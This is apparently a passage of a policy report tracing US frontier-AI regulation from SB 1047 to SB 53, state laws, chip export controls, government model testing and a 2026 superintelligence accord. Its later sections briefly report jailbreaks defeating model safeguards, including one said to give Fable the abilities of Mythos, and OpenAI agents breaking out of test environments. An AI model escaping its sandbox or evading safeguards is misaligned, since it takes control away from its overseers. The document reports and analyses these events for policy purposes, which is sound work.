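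The Trump administration has tried a capability threshold without a compute number. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June 2026 executive order published in the Federal Register, requires agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This could catch a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. It could also leave out a model with modest cyber skills that is dangerous in some other way, such as by helping to design a pathogen.

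The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and that the definition will apparently come from the classified process. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but can't tell from the published text. This is tolerable because the framework is voluntary. It would be much harder to defend in a law with fines, since a company could break the law without having been able to find out what it required.

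Drafters of binding rules have good reason to want a number that companies can calculate themselves. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can usually agree on whether its training took more than 10^26 operations. A regulator can check the company's figure against a cloud provider's records, and a judge doesn't have to choose between rival experts on what the model might do. If the number is already in use, an aide also has less to argue about with committee counsel over where it came from. That may be one reason 10^26 appeared in California's law months after the federal order that made it familiar was revoked.

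The EU's compute threshold is crude and doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, but it can still be useful when experts disagree because it determines who has to produce the evidence. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer can try to persuade the Commission that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. Below that level, the Commission has to make the case that it does.

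## How state bills on catastrophic risk were written and cut down

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most capable models to show that they could prevent a catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they try to prevent one. Letters and committee papers record much of what happened in between, and often show who asked for a change and why.

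### The first version of SB 1047

In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps write the text and find support. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which was worried about the market power of large technology companies.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the bill's 20 March version. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well. Before training one, a developer would have to decide whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties or do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule them out would certify this under penalty of perjury to a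 new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

A developer that couldn't do this had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol, follow official and industry guidance, and be able to shut down every copy. It could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained, and it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

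Other clauses had less to do with catastrophe. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and both cloud companies and developers would have to publish uniform prices. Economic Security California Action supported the pricing rule, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power. Clauses like this bring in allies but also give more people a reason to oppose the bill.

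Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both supported Wiener's bill. Wiener argued, LAist reported, that he was only writing into law the safety tests that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, accused him of forcing developers to engage in "speculative fiction". Committee staff answered by pointing to the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction and the company heads who had signed it. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody serious believed in the danger, but signing the statement didn't commit anyone to the view that a certificate or a shutdown switch would reduce the risk.

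### What committee staff added

The first major rewrite made the bill stricter. In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments in response to several complaints and explained their reasoning for each.

The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer can't certify a model as safe before training it, because it has to train the model in order to test it. Senate staff had rejected this in April, replying that a developer only had to determine whether it could certify the model, and that most would conclude they couldn't. Assembly staff agreed with the Chamber. Their solution was to abolish the exemption for certified models, which made the bill stricter because every developer above the threshold then had to assess its model.

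After the Future of Life Institute told the Senate committee that companies "should not be grading their own homework", Senate staff suggested that Wiener consider outside audits. The Assembly committee made them compulsory from 1 January 2028. A developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a model.

Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, feared they would have to build a shutdown switch that worked on other people's computers. The committee limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

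Staff also found loopholes that nobody in industry had reason to mention. The definition of a developer left out computing clusters, so OpenAI might have escaped the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there. Another clause exempted copies of a model, so a company could have moved its own model to new hardware and called it a copy.

The hardest problem for committee staff was fine-tuning. The bill held the original developer responsible for a model until somebody else fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that brought a new model under the bill. Staff compared this threshold with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and with OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing how a model behaves. That is roughly one part in 65 million of GPT-4's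 training data. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining by strangers. The comparison is rough, since a change in behaviour needn't be dangerous, but the weakness was real. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the thresholds from 2027.

### The August cuts

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was due to consider the bill next, offering support if she accepted a long list of changes. It wanted the state to stop judging safety plans in advance. Companies would write and publish their own plans, and the state would punish them for lying about the plans or not following them. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic called this last part the core of its proposal.

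Anthropic also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to remove the perjury penalty and the rules on cloud customers and pricing. It wanted the bill to protect fewer kinds of whistleblower and to allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours. Its main reason was that nobody yet knew how best to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

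Wiener accepted many of these requests on 15 August. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the new division, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Consumer Watchdog reported that developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Courts already use reasonable care in ordinary negligence cases, while reasonable assurance sounds closer to a guarantee. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would no longer count as its developer. In Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said he had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and had also made changes for open-source developers.

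Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom again on 21 August, saying that the amended bill was halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs. The bill still required audits, though developers didn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. It also kept the rules on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protection. Consumer Watchdog had reported that the attorney general could now seek a court order only after a catastrophe, but Anthropic understood the text to allow one beforehand.

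The amendments won over few other opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained. The US Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature, and OpenAI opposed the bill. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". KQED also quoted an open letter whose four authors thought the bill remarkably light given the size of the danger. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final text the next day.

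### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only models that were expensive and took a lot of computation to train, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. The California Chamber of Commerce had made much the same objection in June, when it argued for regulating risky applications instead of the technology. That approach works for software that screens job applicants, but it is less suited to a model that could help design a pathogen, because the same model might be used mostly to answer customers'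 questions about refunds.

The complaint about thresholds probably wasn't decisive, because Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. He may have changed his mind on expert advice. He may also have cared more about what SB 1047 required of large developers than about how it identified them. Early in his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

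### The expert report and SB 53

In June 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. According to a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group found that the companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". The group recommended that developers disclose more about how they test and secure their models, that government collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and make outside evaluation easier. It accepted training compute as a threshold but advised combining it with other measures. It did not endorse any particular bill.

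Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, moving through the legislature, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0 in May. He amended it in July to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate voted before he added the disclosure rules, so its unanimous vote isn't evidence of support for them. The Assembly passed the fuller version 45 to 7 in September.

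A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes that narrowed the bill again before that vote. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Some kinds of incident would count only if they caused actual harm. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used only internally, instead of publishing those assessments. A false statement would no longer break the law if the developer had made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

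The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom's desk with SB 53 as he signed it.

| Provision | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No such duty | Dropped |
| Liability | Developer must take reasonable care, and the quality of its safety plan counts in court | No new liability for a catastrophe; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules | Dropped |
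| Audits | Compulsory outside audits | No such duty | Dropped |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required of developers with revenue above $500 million | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety risks; no contractors | Weakened |

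SB 53 also omits SB 1047's rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer must publish a plan and follow it, but the state doesn't decide whether the plan is good enough. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) praises the law for helping California "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" serious incidents, whereas SB 1047 was mainly meant to prevent them.

Anthropic supported SB 53, although in August 2024 it had warned Newsom about laws that only require companies to disclose their plans. Companies could publish very weak plans, it wrote, and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It had wanted liability or some other "harder" incentive as well.

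### What came back

New York's RAISE Act was cut down in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and set higher fines for repeat violations.

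Illinois then brought back audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Developers with revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the whistleblower rules, which are stronger than California's, take effect in January 2027. The audit and safety framework requirements follow on 1 January 2028, the date the Assembly committee had picked for SB 1047's audits.

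The Illinois audit is weaker than the one in that committee's June 2024 text, which barred a developer from releasing a model without an auditor's certificate. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the Illinois auditor confirms that a company has kept to its own standards. So a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Still, the audit addresses one of Anthropic's complaints from 2024, that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies followed their plans.

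The law may matter well beyond Illinois. State lawmakers told Dougherty (2026) that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice. Congress could still preempt them.

California returned to outside checks in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the version of his SB 813 that passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7. That version would set up panels of AI experts, academics and government officials to write safety standards. Once a new state commission approved a panel, the panel could certify and monitor developers. The main difference from SB 1047, which made audits compulsory, is that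 SB 813 is voluntary, as reflected in its title, the Voluntary AI Standards Act. AB 1405, as Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Bauer-Kahan had chaired the committee that put compulsory audits into SB 1047.

None of the three states' frontier laws has restored SB 1047's shutdown duty or its liability for catastrophes.

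### Why the stronger duties disappeared

The committee papers give little support to researchers' occasional suspicion that a safety proposal lost its force because staff didn't understand it. Staff did make mistakes. The Senate analysis gave GPT-4 as an example of the frontier models the bill focused on, although Wiener had told the committee that the largest models so far had used only about a tenth of the threshold. But Assembly staff closed loopholes, added audits and found the problem with fine-tuning, and the bill got stronger when staff had the most control over the text. These staff were specialists on policy committees in the state where most of the companies are based, so their work doesn't show how a House assistant covering a dozen subjects would have coped.

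The technical dispute explains more of the cuts. Hinton and Bengio disagreed with Ng about whether the danger was real enough to regulate. Even Anthropic, which believed in the danger and had written one of the first safety policies, didn't think anyone could yet specify which tests were sufficient. It told Newsom that experts were divided partly because rapid progress made regulation urgent but also made good rules hard to write. This uncertainty was a strong reason to drop the "reasonable assurance" requirement and a state office with the power to set standards, so a legislator who took catastrophic risk seriously could still vote for those cuts.

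But scientific doubt can't explain all of the cuts. Doubt about whether AI systems might escape human control is no reason to give contractors who report dangers less protection than employees. Nor is it a reason to cap fines at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company with the heaviest duties. Under SB 1047's March text, the developer of a model that cost $100 million, not counting labour, could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation.

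These cuts look more like the result of industry pressure. In August 2024 Anthropic listed three requests that Wiener hadn't met: removing the rules on cloud customers, allowing more time for incident reports and narrowing whistleblower protection. SB 53 made all three changes, including the 15 days for incident reports that Anthropic had asked for. But it left out liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The trade groups had objected to liability, but several also opposed SB 53, which passed anyway.

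Much of the pressure to change the bill probably came through the governor. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto and needed Newsom's signature on the next. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. No public document shows which company asked that office for which cut, so the match with Anthropic's list is suggestive but not proof.

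The dispute among experts also helps explain why audits could return before the other provisions that were cut. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if nobody agrees on which tests would be enough. A court would have to decide which tests were enough in order to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.

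## How the executive branch turns advice into chip controls and model testing

California took about nineteen months to get from the first version of SB 1047 to a law that makes developers publish their safety plans. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models almost at once, without a new law or a vote. It relied on the same export control powers that officials had used since 2022 to try to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Outside researchers helped shape both that chip policy and the government's programme for testing AI models, and presidents then decided how much of their advice to keep.

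### The research case for controlling chips

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' fund for advanced research. Saif Khan, a CSET analyst, spent the next two years working out where in the AI supply chain a government could usefully intervene.

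AI needs data, algorithms and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of these to restrict at a border, because customs officers can count chips, while anyone can copy data and algorithms to another country in seconds. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and using older or general-purpose ones costs many times more. Only a few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, could make the best chips, and they depended on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. A few friendly governments could therefore decide how much advanced computing power China got.

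At that stage Khan mainly wanted these governments to withhold the manufacturing equipment rather than the chips. China would then still have to buy its best chips from abroad, and the sellers could refuse particular customers, such as the army or surveillance agencies. American companies would keep most of their Chinese sales.

Several CSET staff joined the Biden administration in 2021. Matheny went to the White House, Tarun Chhabra became the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Khan joined the council's staff. Analysts who had written for officials now attended the meetings where departments argue about export rules.

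President Trump's first administration had already begun the policy. It had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American tools, and had pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. CSET added an argument for why chips mattered to AI in particular, and details of which machines and chips to restrict. The drafts of the rule that followed aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from CSET's work.

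### The October 2022 rule and Nvidia's redesigned chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of both chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to China, which went further than Khan's earlier proposal. Officials justified the rule by citing China's use of AI in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. They didn't mention that people might lose control of AI.

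Under the 2022 rule, a company needed a licence to send China a chip that crossed two limits at once, and the bureau would normally refuse it. One limit was a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values:

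312 × 16 = 4,992

The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips, exactly the speed of the A100's links. Link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results.

Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing score unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with its next chip, the H100, calling that version the H800. Slow links leave a chip idle some of the time, but good engineers can reduce the loss by reorganising the work.

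In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed condition, so any chip designed for data centres that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also limited performance relative to a chip's area, to stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below a cut-off at 2,400. The H20 is poor at training but fetches data from memory faster than the H100 does, which makes it good at running trained models (inference). The score doesn't measure memory speed, which became more valuable as developers relied more on inference.

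| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Position under the rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted in 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits, but needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

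When a rule uses a published number, a company can calculate whether its product is covered, but it can also design a product that falls just outside the rule. Officials could close each gap faster than a legislature would have, but they still took a year to restrict the A800, and Chinese companies meanwhile bought large numbers of the redesigned chips.

### The diffusion rule and the H200

The broad export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days, usually called the diffusion rule, was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and close allies. Eighteen close allies could buy with few restrictions, and China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed barred. Most of the rest got a national allowance of 790 million points of processing score up to 2027. An H100 scores 15,824, so this came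 to about 50,000 chips per country:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia and other companies objected, as did some governments in the middle group, which included Poland and Switzerland. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class.

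Trump's officials then reversed their own decisions on China. In April 2025 they told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, they promised to grant the licences, and in August they asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough for them to get "addicted" to American technology.

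That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent. The H200's score is about 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 2022 limit. The bureau put the decision into a rule in January 2026, replacing its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and exports to China can't exceed half the number sold to American customers. Chinese companies still might not get the chips, because Chinese officials reportedly told customs agents in January not to let them in.

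Khan had wanted China to depend on foreign chips so that democracies could decide who got them, whereas Lutnick used dependence as a reason to sell. By then Khan had moved to the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and was arguing publicly against selling China Nvidia's stronger chips. He knew the subject as well as he had in 2022, but no longer worked for a president who agreed with him.

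### Do the controls work?

Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors both customers and a reason to improve. He has an obvious interest in selling chips, but analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that favours stricter enforcement, also believe that many chips get past the controls. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

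The critics' best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model rivalling leading American ones in January 2025. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model with about 2,000 H800s. Critics concluded that Chinese engineers had learned to do more with less computing power because of the controls. Supporters replied that the 2022 rule had not covered the chips DeepSeek used, and that its founder had named the chip embargo, rather than money, as the company's main problem.

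The head of the bureau told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If that was right, smuggling may have brought in nearly as many chips in a year as China's leading producer could make. The controls seem to have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China without coming close to cutting off the supply. It is harder to judge whether they backfired, because China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and nobody can observe how quickly that industry would have grown with easier access to Nvidia's products.

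### Why officials accepted this argument

Officials could easily accept the case for chip controls because it involved a clear adversary, a specific product and an agency with the legal power to act. Someone who thought human-level AI was decades away could still support the controls because the Chinese military might use the chips to design weapons. The risk of losing control of AI doesn't come from a foreign adversary, and the obvious remedies would restrict American companies and require laws that Congress hasn't passed.

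Some supporters of chip controls were worried about both dangers. They reasoned that if China fell behind, American developers could spend longer on safety. Officials could adopt the policy without accepting that reasoning, or even hearing it, which made the controls easier to win but meant the administration had endorsed only the goal of staying ahead. The argument that won the controls would count against a researcher who later asked the leading American companies to slow down.

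### The AI Safety Institute and CAISI

Model testing began with a broader idea of danger. The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. The institute had no power over developers, so it had to ask for access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release.

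Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to defeat its safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Most of the American testers' attempts succeeded. The institute published the result, noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and left Anthropic to decide how to respond.

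When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. As CAISI, it would make voluntary agreements with developers and look for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. Much of the technical work could continue under this description. But focusing on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that testers can show today over the worst forms of loss of control, which concern systems that don't exist yet.

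CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek fitted the new priorities well. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The old institute could have run the same test, but Lutnick cited the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so a safety result also helped to promote American products.

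### Writing the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) summarises its three aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The White House had asked the public for suggestions that February and received more than 10,000 comments. Dean Ball, who had joined its science office from the Mercatus Center in April, has since described himself as the plan's primary staff drafter. The plan carried the names of three officials senior to him, including David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI. An analyst with three months in government could therefore shape the text more than almost any commenter, although his superiors had to approve it.

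The plan included several measures that safety researchers wanted, such as giving CAISI a leading role in testing frontier models for national security risks and supporting research into how models work and how to control them. It presented poor understanding of AI systems mainly as an obstacle to using them in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This framing was a practical way to fund control research in an administration that disliked talk of catastrophe, but it gave officials no reason to delay a powerful model that the military didn't plan to use.

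The plan also recommended enforcing chip controls more strictly and adding features to chips that would let officials verify their location. Nine days before it was published, Trump's administration had agreed to allow H20 sales to China, and less than five months after publication he approved H200 sales there. Agencies take recommendations in a presidential plan seriously, but the president doesn't have to follow them.

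### The testing order of June 2026

Security officials could demonstrate the danger of Anthropic's Mythos, a model able to find and exploit serious software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, to help them strengthen their defences. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported argument inside the administration between officials alarmed by such models and others who feared that safety reviews would hold back innovation.

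Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order, then cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks objected overnight. Sacks, who no longer held his White House post, reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

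He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that developers would offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days, rather than up to 90, before giving it to other trusted partners. The three men's objections had nearly stopped the plan, although it already imposed no duty on anyone. The comparison with medicines was misleading even for the May draft, since both versions ruled out using the framework to create a compulsory licence.

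Under the order published in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the tests and the framework. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of those they must consult, and Trump didn't mention CAISI. The threshold depends only on cyber skills, so a model that resists human control falls outside the order unless it is also good at hacking. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

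Critics disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement would be. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntary character a "fiction". Thierer expected officials to use the open-ended order to gain influence over other aspects of AI, including content. Mondaq noted that the order contained no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who would get a model early, although early access to a powerful hacking tool is valuable to a security company.

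### An export ban on two models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing power to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, and the company responded by disabling both models for every customer. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that was said to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that other public models could be jailbroken in similar ways.

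The June order says only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. It didn't change the department's export control powers, which were enough to take a model off the market worldwide.

The department first allowed some approved American organisations to use Mythos, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones. Anthropic, whose products had been switched off for eighteen days, had promised more than the voluntary framework asked of any company.

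OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". Someone who considers Mythos a serious threat could still share his objection and want published rules about who gets access, since officials might otherwise favour companies with good political connections.

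In 2024 government testers defeated a model's safeguards and published a report, while in 2026 a similar discovery led to two models being taken off the market. Mythos was much better at hacking than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may justify the different response. But the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether Fable's weakness was worse than those of models that stayed on sale.

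Officials weren't acting together either. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models, and the two were still in court. Meanwhile, the White House was consulting Anthropic on the order and the company's latest releases, according to 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies*.

### The review that nobody can read

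The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and called in the leading developers to discuss it. 10News reports that large AI companies had worked closely with the White House on the order and the framework. Even so, people at the companies didn't know which models the framework would cover or who in government would lead the reviews. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce had been heading the effort.

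The order requires the tests to be classified, which is reasonable because a detailed test of hacking ability could teach people to hack. It doesn't require officials to hide the framework itself, but they did, and it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The best public clue to its contents is second-hand. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion article, relays an Axios report in which three unnamed sources said that the review exempts open models, which anyone can download. If this is right, the review leaves out the models for which early testing would matter most, because a developer can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Officials may have considered the best open models too weak to worry about, or may not have wanted to put American open models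 at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

The secrecy also limits what researchers can contribute. They were able to criticise the European compute threshold because they could read it and calculate which models it would cover. Outsiders can't check whether the classified tests miss an important skill, or whether the National Security Agency has set the threshold too high. Company staff with security clearances can, so the government will get most of its technical criticism from the companies it is testing.

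### Trump's answer to the warnings

By September the heads of several AI companies were publicly warning about the speed of development, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments more than once. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump resisted tighter rules, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese companies and that federal law enforcement could deal with criminals who misuse AI. The second argument addresses misuse by people, but not cases where an AI system breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

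On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee will receive both sets of results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

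Unintended access is a form of loss of control, so the accord covers a danger that the June order left out. It also includes outside audits, which Illinois has made compulsory and California dropped. But the companies choose their own auditors, who have no common test to apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that breaks it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic suggests that his anger could have serious consequences, though the accord doesn't specify what would provoke it.

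The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most of their documents. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, he wanted to improve the technology's image, at a time when a Quinnipiac poll found 71 per cent of people in favour of stricter guardrails. Until officials propose a new definition, the term covers everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, including systems far less capable than people. Officials could now read researchers' calls to delay superintelligence as a demand to stop all work on AI.

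### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer, financial regulator and federal prosecutor with no background in technology. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

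KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton had told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause was a good strategy. His reasons, given in a Wall Street Journal interview that AFP quotes, were that coming second would increase the risks from adversaries and that being first would make the country better able to deal with them. This applies Sullivan's 2022 argument to AI as a whole. It rests on the assumption that the country in front can control what it builds, as does the race to build first that worried Orpheus.

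Trump continued to take advice from Sacks and Nvidia's Huang. Sacks had by then backed the AI executives' warnings and their talk of slowing down, but wrote that they should stop pretending they needed "anyone else's permission". This fits his opposition to the May draft, since in both cases he wanted companies to decide for themselves. Some executives wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

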